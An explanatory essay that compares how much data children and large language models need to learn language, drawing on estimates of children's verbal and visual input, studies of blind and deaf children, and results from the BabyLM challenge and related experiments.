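# Human and language model sample efficiency, and what the difference says about the distance to general intelligence

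## What is the argument from sample efficiency?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train the most capable ones, called frontier models, on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. A child learns to talk, and soon to reason about unfamiliar games and gadgets, from the language of the people nearby. A frontier model takes in roughly a hundred thousand times as many words as the child.

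Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People need far less data than language models, and the argument from sample efficiency starts from the ratio between the two amounts. Those who make the argument conclude that language models memorise while people understand, and that general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform nearly any intellectual task at human level, is a long way off. Others take the same ratio as a sign that a much better learning method is yet to be found, or object that the two figures measure different things.

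### How a model uses its data

A model receives text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A hundred English words make roughly 130 tokens on average, so the difference between counting words and counting tokens hardly matters beside a ratio of a hundred thousand. The model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the tokens. The parameters usually start out random, and training then sets their values.

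The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and shifts each parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Then it moves on, through trillions of tokens. The average error along the way is the loss,

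$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right one. If the model gave it one chance in two, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one chance in a hundred it adds 4.6. Lower is better. Loss measures prediction, though, and nobody grades a child on predicting the next word of a web page, so a comparison between the two needs some other yardstick.

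A later stage of training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model receives a problem and may take thousands of steps to produce a solution. A grader, often an automatic check of the answer, scores the solution, and that single score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it receives the score, which is one reason the method needs so many attempts.

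Let $D(P)$ be the amount of data a learner needs to reach performance $P$. The efficiency gap between models and people is the ratio $D_{\text{model}}(P)/D_{\text{human}}(P)$, and its size depends on what counts as data and which performance is held equal. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) put the gap for that year's models at a factor of a thousand to a hundred thousand. He warned that some of the apparent difference may come from the tests, because researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expected a gap to remain after fairer testing, because adults who pass most of the tests given to models have encountered far less language.

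Compute efficiency, unlike sample efficiency, measures how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If an engineer rewrites the training software so that every step takes half the arithmetic, training gets cheaper, but the model needs exactly as many tokens as before. Running the same text through the model four times may help it learn more from each page, but makes training more expensive. A falling price for a given level of performance is therefore not evidence that models have begun to learn more like people do.

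### Starting from nothing, and adding one skill

People use "sample efficiency" for two quantities, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The first is the data a learner needs to get from nothing to general competence, which means from birth to adulthood for a human and from random parameters to the end of training for a language model. The second is the data an already competent learner needs to learn one more skill.

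Driving is a favourite example, but it easily mixes up learning one new skill with learning from scratch. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, as Patel (2026) notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while Waymo and Tesla have needed vastly more to train their cars. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years seeing, moving and riding in the back seat, and a driving network that starts from random parameters has to learn all of that as well. Patel counts those sixteen years as part of the human's training and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude.

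Sutskever's analogy concerns only the learning of a new skill. He imagines two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises every proof technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asks which will have the better career. Patel picks the second, and Sutskever agrees. He says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more. The analogy proves nothing by itself, but it makes clear that the criticism still applies even if all the model's pretraining is left out of the comparison.

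Patel makes the same point about pretrained models, which still need a great deal of data for each new skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred different professors. The trillions of pretraining tokens may make up for the evolution that a network never had, but that would not explain why the model still needs so much data after pretraining. His evidence is how companies now add skills. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data, in which the developer uses computation to generate many attempts, keeps the ones that pass the check, and trains the model to predict them. This works only if the model already has some chance of producing a right answer, so the companies first pay human experts, at least hundreds for each skill by his account, to write sample solutions, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. He points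 to job advertisements for specialists who will convert old documents into polished Word files. The training procedure then generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at each exercise, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

In-context learning is a large exception. A model can pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, and a page of documentation can be enough. Frank's comparison connects the two quantities, because he is impressed that people become quick learners of new tasks after so little data. In 2023, this ability seemed to him to appear in models only at very large scales of training.

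### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People become generally competent on little data.
2. Language models need vastly more data to reach comparable competence.
3. A learner that understood its material would not need so much.
4. So language models memorise their material and do not understand it.
5. So general intelligence is far off.

Steps 1 and 2 are matters of measurement, while step 3 is conceptual and has some merit. *Learning Language is Harder Than You Think*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, uses errors such as "I breaked the window" as evidence that children don't just repeat what they have memorised. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models. A child who says "breaked" has presumably never heard an adult say it, and so must have applied a rule. A learner with the rule for the past tense doesn't need a separate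 example for each of several thousand verbs. A learner that stores the forms one at a time needs an example of every one, so we would expect it to need a huge amount of data.

A learner that finds rules slowly would also need a lot of data. A network that begins with almost no assumptions about which patterns are likely has to see a great many cases before it settles on the right one, but it may then apply that pattern to new cases as reliably as anybody. The quantity of data measures how long the search took. To find out what the network learned, one has to test it on cases that were not in its training data. So step 4 follows only if slow learners never arrive at rules, and people who make the argument usually give no reason to believe that.

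Differences in breadth also complicate the comparison. The model's trillions of tokens cover law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and no child learns all that. Sutskever says a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model, but knows it "much more deeply". If he is right, the two learners never quite reach the "comparable competence" in step 2.

Step 5 is a separate inference that could be right or wrong whether or not step 4 is true. Someone might accept that today's models memorise and still expect general intelligence soon, because a better training method could appear next year. It is also possible to deny that they memorise and still expect a long wait, but this requires the further premise that learning quickly is part of general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet takes a similar view, defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

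Saying that general intelligence is "far" can mean that it is many years away, that ideas are missing and nobody yet knows what to build, or that the method exists but the computers are too small. In the last case, the distance shrinks as fast as companies build data centres. People who show that ideas are missing often write as though they had also shown that many years remain, but this doesn't follow, because a missing idea may take thirty years to find or be found within months. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think current methods lack something fundamental, but they differ sharply over how reassuring that is.

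### Who argues this way

The plainest statement of the case for step 5 is *AI Learning Efficiency*, a teaching page on the Wellesley College computer science site. Its author calculates that, even on very generous assumptions, a child hears only about a hundred million words by the age of four, and guesses that the true figure is ten or a hundred times smaller. Language models need at least billions of tokens. The author argues that a system that learns so inefficiently lacks an important part of what people mean by intelligence, and that whatever intelligence it has is by definition narrow. On this view, any program that learned language from only millions of tokens would either start from an already trained model or use a different technique altogether. The page uses "far" to mean that fundamental breakthroughs are missing and that spending money on larger language models will not produce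 them. It does not claim that the models memorise.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "by definition". If fast learning is part of what "general intelligence" means, then a slow learner doesn't qualify, no matter how many jobs it can do. That makes the conclusion hard to refute, because it implies so little about what the machine will be able to do.

Other writers stay closer to step 4. In The India Forum's *Beyond Big Data* (2026), the biolinguist Sayantan Mandal and the cognitive neuroscientist Rakesh Sengupta contrast children, who converge on a grammar from fragmentary speech, with models that learn from vast datasets, and argue that a model can be useful without understanding. They treat the amount of data as a symptom, and rest their case mainly on the claim that the human brain admits only certain kinds of grammar, while a model will learn any statistical pattern. *Language Learning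 in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian research institute Amii, makes the narrower claim that models probably still rely on memorisation instead of reasoning in some cases. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum illustrates the underlying intuition with systems that beat human biologists at protein folding but do not know what a protein is. His example concerns specialised software, however. A language model can explain at some length what a protein is, and the dispute is over how far such an explanation shows understanding.

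Researchers who build these systems tend to interpret the gap as a sign that important ideas are missing. Sutskever says models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform them, so he expects a return to research. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue in a March 2026 paper, described in The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, that current systems separate learning by observation from learning by action and do all of it before release. They propose a third component that decides, moment by moment, which kind of learning to use.

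Patel states the problem more forcefully than any of them but draws a milder conclusion. His essay begins, "One definition of intelligence is sample efficiency", and he doubts that the field has made training much more sample-efficient over the last few years. He thinks developers have instead widened and improved the data. He cites a finding from the research institute Epoch AI that models with freely downloadable parameters trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that rivals can collect training data from a leading model's public output but cannot copy its unpublished engineering tricks that way, so the data must account for most of the recent progress. This inference is suggestive at best, because tricks also spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

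But Patel does not think automation has to wait for efficient learners. Office work consists largely of common tasks, which a company can train a model on. It would be impractical to train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before writing decent software, but a company can train a model on those repositories once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel makes an exception for jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering, and would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026. He says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency, but he leaves the question of whether inefficient learners can do that to a later essay.

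### The main replies

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Some object to the first step because a word count leaves out the sights, sounds, touch and conversation that a child also learns from. Others hold that evolution did much of the learning in advance, so a newborn starts with priors, assumptions about the world that a network with random parameters has to extract from data. Another objection, to step 3, is that a network might need more text simply because it is small, since larger models need less data to reach the same loss and the brain probably has many more connections than any current model has parameters. Still others object only at step 4, arguing that what matters is what a system can do, regardless of how much training it needed.

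## How much data does a child take in?

Words are the easiest part of a child's input to count. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) estimated from recordings of families that children between two months and four years old hear a few million words a year from adults. A LessWrong post written partly in answer to Byrnes extends that rate to age twelve, which gives tens of millions of words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, round the figure up to 100 million by age thirteen.

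Complete counts are hard to collect, so Frank extrapolates from samples and gives a range. At the upper end, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and more than 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year and might have taken in 400 million by twenty. At the lower end, children who grow up around little talk hear perhaps 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and, if they never read, about 30 million by twenty. The extremes differ more than tenfold, yet Frank points out that a child at the lower end can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

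Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, and gets about 200 million by adulthood. Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers begin to produce sentences after taking in 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). The Wellesley teaching page allows for 100 million words by age four, which is more than Frank's upper figure for a five-year-old.

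Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. For those that publish it, the LessWrong post lists about 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by the word counts gives the ratios below, which would each be about a quarter lower if the words were first converted to tokens.

| Person | Words taken in | Ratio to 15 trillion tokens | Ratio to 40 trillion tokens |
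|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to form sentences | 10–30 million | 500,000–1.5 million | 1.3–4 million |
| Five-year-old, Frank's upper figure | 60 million | 250,000 | 670,000 |
| Child of twelve or thirteen | 100 million | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| Adult, Patel's figure | 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| Well-read twenty-year-old, Frank's upper figure | 400 million | 38,000 | 100,000 |
| Twenty-year-old with little language and no reading | 30 million | 500,000 | 1.3 million |

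The size of the gap therefore depends on the age of the person being compared, and is about a hundred thousand for an adult and a million for a toddler. Patel's "close to a million fold" uses an adult, but it requires a training corpus of about 200 trillion tokens, near the top of the range he gives for frontier models. The toddler ratios are the least fair, because a model trained on 15 trillion tokens can do much more than form sentences, and it could form them long before its training ended.

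The ratios have also grown because developers train on more text, not because models have become worse at learning. When Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude in 2023, he was using GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, with 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, with a trillion. GPT-3 had about 1,250 times as much language as his well-read twenty-year-old. For the same twenty-year-old, the ratio is now 38,000 to 100,000, which is thirty to eighty times higher. Developers used more text because it kept making the models better. The size of a corpus is the amount a developer chose to use, so it sets only an upper limit on $D_{\text{model}}(P)$, the amount a model needs for a given performance.

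### Counting the senses

A child also takes in sights, sounds and touch along with words. According to the LessWrong post, a child learns most of what a word means without language and then attaches the label, while a model trained only on text must infer the meaning from the surrounding words. If so, a word count leaves out most of the child's training data.

The best-known attempt to put a number on the missing part comes from Yann LeCun, who for years was Meta's chief AI scientist and who thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed two million fibres in the two optic nerves, ten bytes a second along each fibre, and the 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds) that a four-year-old has spent awake:

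$$2\times10^{6}\ \text{fibres}\;\times\;10\ \text{bytes/s}\;\times\;5.76\times10^{7}\ \text{s}\;\approx\;1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is 1.15 petabytes, or 1,150 terabytes. For the language model, he assumed ten trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes, so the four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he added that a person would need 170,000 years to read the text at eight hours a day. He concluded that people learn mostly by observing and interacting with the world, and much less through language.

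LeCun's later versions of the calculation use much lower rates. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as putting the optic nerve at about one megabyte a second, which he rounds to 100 terabytes over four years, the same as the text used to train a big language model. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes a filmed interview in which he gives two megabytes a second and again a total of about 100 terabytes. He compares this with 20 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. His estimate of the eye's data rate is now a tenth of what it was and his figure for the text has tripled, so the child's advantage has shrunk from 57-fold to a little under twofold. LeCun also says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet, and at 30 trillion the model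 would take in about as much data as the child.

He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The equal totals partly support this, since a four-year-old has taken in plenty of data, as many bytes as a person would take 400,000 years to read. But they no longer show that a child sees far more than a model reads, although the *Economist Writing Every Day* post still introduces the numbers that way.

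The lower rates fit the measurements better. Koch and colleagues (2006), whose result the LessWrong post uses to correct LeCun, studied ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, in the retinas of guinea pigs shown naturalistic scenes. Assuming that the fibres signal more or less independently, they estimated that a human retina, with about a million such cells, sends ten million bits a second. That is ten bits a second per fibre, whereas LeCun's 2024 slides had ten bytes, or eighty bits. If neighbouring fibres partly repeat one another, the true figure is lower. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes a retina with about 100 million neurons but only a million outgoing fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. If each signal is worth one bit, the total is again about ten million bits a second.

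The LessWrong post makes two further corrections. It counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to the total, because both eyes see largely the same scene, and it raises the amount of text to 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes. With these corrections, a child's eyes have sent about 300 terabytes by the age of twelve, after some 200 million waking seconds, which is roughly four times the text. LeCun's 2024 assumptions, extended to the same age, give a ratio of 170. At the corrected rate, a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 86 terabytes, nearly the same amount as the text.

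### Bytes, information and tokens

Storing a token takes two bytes, because picking one from a list of 65,000 takes sixteen bits. But most tokens are partly predictable from the ones before, and a good enough predictor could compress English text to about one bit per letter, or four bits per token. At that rate, 40 trillion tokens hold $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits of information, and the twelve-year-old's lead grows from fourfold to fifteenfold. The LessWrong post gives fifteen as its best guess for vision and suggests that the other senses might double it.

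This comparison compresses text much more than sight. The four bits are what is left after a predictor has used all the patterns it has learned in language. The retina also removes some repetition, but it still sends much the same signal throughout an hour that a child spends looking at the same bedroom wall. The post acknowledges that it has not subtracted repetition over such longer stretches. Treating sight like text would require knowing how much of the retinal signal a good predictor of scenes would fail to predict, and the post has no figure for that. If such a predictor could predict fourteen fifteenths of the signal, the lead would disappear.

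Text is repetitive too. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, an essay on the blog nonint.com, points out that people write about politics, food and sport every day, and argues that repetition helps a learner find out what matters. The essay also calculates how much information a three-year-old would have to take in during each waking second to match a given model. For Llama 65B, a Meta model that learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, this break-even rate is 474,000 bits a second. According to the essay, almost any estimate of vision would exceed that, and Koch's rate is about twenty-five times as high. But training sets have grown since Llama 65B, and for a corpus of 40 trillion tokens the break-even rate is 13.5 million bits a second, slightly more than the eyes send.

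Counting data at the sense organs gives much larger totals. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* estimates that the receptors in the eyes, ears, skin, nose and tongue could register about 159 petabytes over thirty years, or nearly 32,000 trillion tokens at five bytes each. This is meant as a high upper bound. As a commenter on the post objected, most visual data never get from the retina to the optic nerve. A loss of around 99.9 percent, the figure that came up in the exchange, would leave about 32 trillion tokens, which is the size of a present-day training corpus.

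LeCun's research suggests that a learner should discard still more. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains that a system trying to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel produces a blur, because the scene contains too much unpredictable detail. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract summary of the scene and predicts only the summary. If this is the right way to learn from sight, a good part of the original petabyte was not useful training data.

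*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) examines how little information a person can deliberately use. It estimates that ordinary speech carries about 13 bits a second, while the senses together gather something like a billion. One of its examples is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Picking out one of the cube's $4.3\times10^{19}$ arrangements takes 65 bits, so even an expert who was only perceiving took in just 12 bits or so a second. At 13 bits a second, a child would take in about a third of a gigabyte in twelve years. The model would again have taken in more data, by a factor of about 60,000. But this is surely too strict a measure of training data, since people learn to balance, recognise faces and judge distances without attending to most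 of the information they use.

Patel counts in tokens instead. He estimates that all the sensory input from birth to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still far fewer than in the model's training data. He shows no working, but the figure amounts to between a few dozen and perhaps a thousand tokens per waking second. That is about what a multimodal model (one that takes in images as well as text) might use if it processed one picture a second, cut into a few hundred patches. The LessWrong post claims that the same stream, counted in such tokens, plausibly matches or exceeds a frontier corpus. Its calculation is in bits, though, and an image token holds far more bits than a text token. A text token is one choice from a fixed list, whereas an image token is typically a long row of numbers that summarises a patch of the picture. At a few hundred tokens a second,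 each would have to carry tens of thousands of bits of the retinal signal. The two estimates can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand for the same child, even if the arithmetic in both is correct.

The next table compares the data a child takes in by age twelve with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, using the different units. Patel's estimate runs to adulthood instead.

| Unit | Child | Text corpus | Which is larger |
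|---|---|---|---|
| Words or text tokens | 100 million | 40 trillion | Corpus, 400,000 times |
| Information at the rate of speech | $2.6\times10^{9}$ bits | $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits | Corpus, 60,000 times |
| Multimodal tokens (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions | 40 trillion | Corpus, hundreds to thousands of times |
| Retinal output against stored text | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Child, 4 times |
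| Retinal output against compressed text | $2.4\times10^{15}$ bits | $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits | Child, 15 times |
| Optic nerve at LeCun's 2024 rate | 3,450 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Child, 43 times |
| Signals at the receptors | 63,000 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Child, 800 times |

The answers span more than eight orders of magnitude, and we can't settle which unit to use by doing more arithmetic. It helps more to check whether people who receive much less sensory input learn less.

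### People who cannot see or hear

Patel argues that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart. Byrnes makes a similar argument about people blind from birth and deafblind people in a comment on the LessWrong post. He adds that any plot comparing human sensory data with a model's training data should include blind and deafblind people, and should count the model's training images as well as its text.

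The strength of this argument depends on how much of the child's sensory data is visual. Byrnes, going from memory, thinks it is more than 99 percent. If he is right, a twelve-year-old blind from birth has received at most about $2.4\times10^{13}$ bits, a seventh of the information in the text corpus, whereas a sighted child has received fifteen times as much as the corpus contains. Counting at the receptors puts vision at about 96 percent of the total. But the LessWrong post's guess that the other senses might double the total implies that vision is only about half, in which case a blind child would still receive more than the model. Byrnes says the right way to calculate the share is controversial.

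Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites a study, but research on blind children supports them, at least for language. Landau and Gleitman, in *Language and Experience* (1985), found that children blind from birth learned to talk much as sighted children do, after a slower start, and even learned the words for seeing. When told to look up, one blind girl raised her hands and kept her face where it was, because for her "look" meant exploring by touch. She had grounded the word in experience, as the sensory reply requires, but with only a small fraction of the bytes that a sighted child receives.

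People make confident claims about deafblindness on thin evidence. Helen Keller, the usual example, could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. Many conditions that leave a child deaf and blind from birth also affect the brain, so it is hard to tell which effects come from the lack of sight and hearing alone.

Deafness can cut off language as well as sound. Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully general intelligences. He gives no count, and a child in a signing household may see a lot of language each day. Getting language late, however, does great harm. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, in *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (2002), compared deaf adults who had an accessible language in early childhood, spoken or signed, with deaf adults who had little or none. The first group could learn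 a new language well later in life, while the second did poorly even after years of use. The effect extends beyond grammar. Schick and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, found that deaf children with deaf parents, who sign to them from the start, did as well as hearing children on tests of reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs, while deaf children with hearing parents lagged behind.

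These results are a problem for any theory that measures a child's education in bytes. The eyes send about a million times as much information each second as speech carries. Yet a child blind from birth can still become a competent speaker, while a child who misses out on language in the early years may never fully make up the loss. Because early language comes with conversation and company, the studies cannot separate the harm of missing words from the harm of missing the exchanges in which people use them.

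A stronger version of the sensory reply concerns the kind of data children get rather than the amount. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, in the institute's *Brains over Bots*, stresses that children seek out experience by crawling towards new toys, putting things in their mouths and pointing at whatever interests them. Blind children do most of this too. A child can also ask about what puzzles her, whereas a model in pretraining gets the next page whether or not it needs it. Frank adds that adults simplify their speech to children and involve them in the conversation. The LessWrong post argues that a tailored curriculum probably doesn't matter much, since children learn most things without one and adults become fluent faster by living among speakers than by sitting in a classroom. That is a fair objection to the point about simplified speech, but it doesn't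 address the value of choosing what to look at and whom to ask.

Even if the kind of data explains the gap, the gap is still real. A model that needs a hundred thousand times as many words as a child because its training doesn't let it ask questions is inefficient in its present form. The remedy would be to gather data differently, since more text of the same sort would not fix this.

### What the two learners learn

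All these ratios compare the amount of data each learner took in, without adjusting for differences in what they learned. By the ratios in the first table, 15 to 40 trillion tokens is about as much language as 38,000 to 100,000 well-read twenty-year-olds have taken in combined. The model also covers far more subjects and languages than any one of them, which explains part of the gap.

It is hard to say how much of the gap this breadth explains, but we can put a rough limit on it. Suppose the model knows as much as a thousand specialists who share no knowledge and have each taken in 400 million words. Together they have taken in 400 billion words, and comparing the model with that total lowers the ratio from 100,000 to 100. But real specialists all know ordinary language and everyday facts. A single learner with all thousand specialisms would have to learn these only once, and so would need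 far fewer than 400 billion words. A thousand specialists' worth of breadth therefore lowers the ratio by less than a factor of a thousand.

LeCun's comparison is also weaker because the child and the model learn different things. A child uses what she sees to learn to catch a ball, find her way home and tell her aunt from her mother, and nobody expects a text model to do any of these. Counting every byte from the retina as data for learning to talk and reason is as unfair as counting the model's Icelandic training text when the test is in English.

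A fair test would compare how much data children and language models need to reach the same outcome. Frank wants the same evaluation for both and names two attempts: MEWL, a set of word-learning tasks, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which tests simple social reasoning. Even these are difficult to give to both, because most experiments with children use pictures and objects, while a language model may take in only text.

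The other approach is to train a model on only as many words as a child receives. If breadth explained the whole gap, that model should be competent within a narrow range, able to talk about breakfast and toys but not contract law. Wilkins quotes Frank as saying that if you train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". But GPT-2 was an early general-purpose model, and a model designed for small amounts of data might do better.

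## What do models learn from a child's share of data?

Researchers can train a model on a child's share of data and test what it learns. They can also run experiments that nobody could run on a child, such as replacing all her conversations with storybooks or reversing the order of her experiences.

The largest effort of this kind is BabyLM. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) invited researchers to train the best model they could on either 10 million words or 100 million, the latter being roughly what a child has encountered by age thirteen. The 100-million-word corpus the organisers offered in 2024 contained 29 million words of recorded talk between young children and adults, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles, with smaller amounts of adult conversation and simply written encyclopedia articles. Entrants could also assemble their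 own text.

### Good grammar, little knowledge

BLiMP, the main grammar test, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The toys in the box are broken" and "The toys in the box is broken". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50 percent. A supplement covers dialogue and other topics BLiMP omits. GLUE is a set of comprehension tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. EWoK tests everyday knowledge, also by comparing probabilities. For example, if Maya faces a door and then turns left, a model should assign a higher probability to the door being on her right than on her left.

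Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, compared 64 models from 31 teams. A model called GPT-BERT won at both sizes, with these percentage scores:

| Test | Best baseline, 100 million words | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 69.2 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| BLiMP supplement | 66.5 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| GLUE (comprehension) | 68.4 | 76.5 | 81.5 |
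| EWoK (world knowledge) | 51.9 | 54.6 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT trains one network both to predict the next token, as GPT models do, and to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, as BERT models do. It performed well with about one part prediction to seven parts blank-filling. Blank-filling probably helps when text is scarce because each pass over a sentence can hide different words, which gives the model a new problem to learn from.

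On BLiMP, the larger GPT-BERT came within 2.5 points of the human score. The smaller one, trained on 10 million words, beat a Llama model that had trained on far more text and that the organisers had included as an upper reference point. The efficiency gap has therefore nearly disappeared for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The smaller GPT-BERT also beat the organisers' best baseline on every test with a tenth of the words, so its better recipe more than made up for having less data. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-BERT's advantage, because the baseline trained unstably and GPT-BERT's developers had adjusted their training text to suit the tests.

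Most models scored close to 50 percent on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, and training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text raised its score by less than four points. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the corpus may not contain the knowledge, or that current designs learn linguistic patterns more easily than facts about objects and people. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Some of this knowledge is rarely written down, such as where a door will be after somebody turns left, but a child can learn it by moving around.

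The comprehension scores reflect further training on each GLUE task. The organisers let every team do this because their own baselines often did no better than chance when given the tasks in a prompt, with or without examples. Those baselines largely lacked in-context learning, the closest thing a language model has to a child's ability to pick up a new game. The tests also never required a model to write a sentence. Frank's remark that GPT-2 becomes a "nonsense generator" when trained on only as many words as a child gets is therefore compatible with a high score on BLiMP, since a model can rank other people's sentences well without being able to write sensible ones.

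Even the word limit is less strict than it looks. Some teams trained on stories and paraphrases written by GPT-4, which had itself been trained on an enormous corpus. Most teams also went through their text many times, and models that used more computation tended to score higher. One team made 72 passes, and its model also beat the baselines. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) recounts that the organisers of the early editions set no limit on passes because people, too, can learn again from remembered conversations. That is reasonable, but it means some of the best results use little text and a great deal of computation.

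The competition is now in its fourth edition, which includes a multilingual track. The winner of the 10-million-word track in the third edition was trained on text that contained no speech addressed to children. This is some evidence against the idea that children learn so fast because of how their parents talk to them.

### Is a child's input better data?

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested that idea directly in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* They trained the small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 29 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. They also trained identical models on the same amount of text from two other sources: invented conversations, written by GPT-4, with children aged two, five, ten and fifteen, and a sample of the mixed BabyLM corpus.

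They tested grammar with Zorro, which uses sentence pairs as BLiMP does, but with a child's vocabulary. For meaning, they measured how closely a model's word-similarity scores matched people's judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training text, 29 million words | Grammar | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children | 77.8% | 0.24 |
| Invented conversations | 79.4% | 0.41 |
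| Mixed BabyLM text | 81.8% | 0.42 |

Real conversation with children came last on both. This may be partly because about 90 percent of the CHILDES data comes from conversations with children aged two to five, while the similarity tests use adults' ratings of adult vocabulary. Transcripts also contain false starts and garbled words.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the conversations matters. If parents naturally teach by moving from simple talk to complex, a model should do best when it receives the conversations in order of the child's age. On CHILDES, that order gave 73.5 percent on grammar, the reverse order 74.2 and a random order 74.8. The invented conversations gave 77.2, 75.8 and 77.5. Age order did not beat random order in either case. The BabyLM results are consistent with this, since curriculum learning (arranging the material from easy to hard) was the most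 popular approach in 2024 and was associated with slightly lower scores. Shuffling the sentences within each conversation lowered the grammar score by 1.6 points for the invented conversations and 0.4 for the real ones. But each of these models started from the same random seed, so the smaller difference may be due to chance.

Feng and colleagues conclude that children learn far more efficiently than current language models do, not that they have better data. The experiment supports this for the words themselves, but it can't rule out that children's data are better in ways a transcript doesn't record. For example, "Put that one in there" is much more useful to a learner that can see the speaker's hand than to one that has only the text.

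### Through a child's eyes and ears

A few researchers have tried to add what the transcript leaves out. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about one percent of his waking life in that period. The video provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 utterances, with each utterance matched to the frames recorded at the time.

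Their network turns each picture and each utterance into a list of numbers. As Vong explained in MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and the words occurred at the same moment, and less similar when they did not. If the word "ball" is often spoken while a ball is in view, the word and the sight end up with similar lists. The words often don't match what the boy sees. In one frame, he is looking at a shape sorter while a parent talks about string.

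In the test, the network matched a word to one of four pictures and chose correctly about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It could also recognise some balls and chairs that the boy had never seen. But the network received written words, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and the test used objects common in the boy's home.

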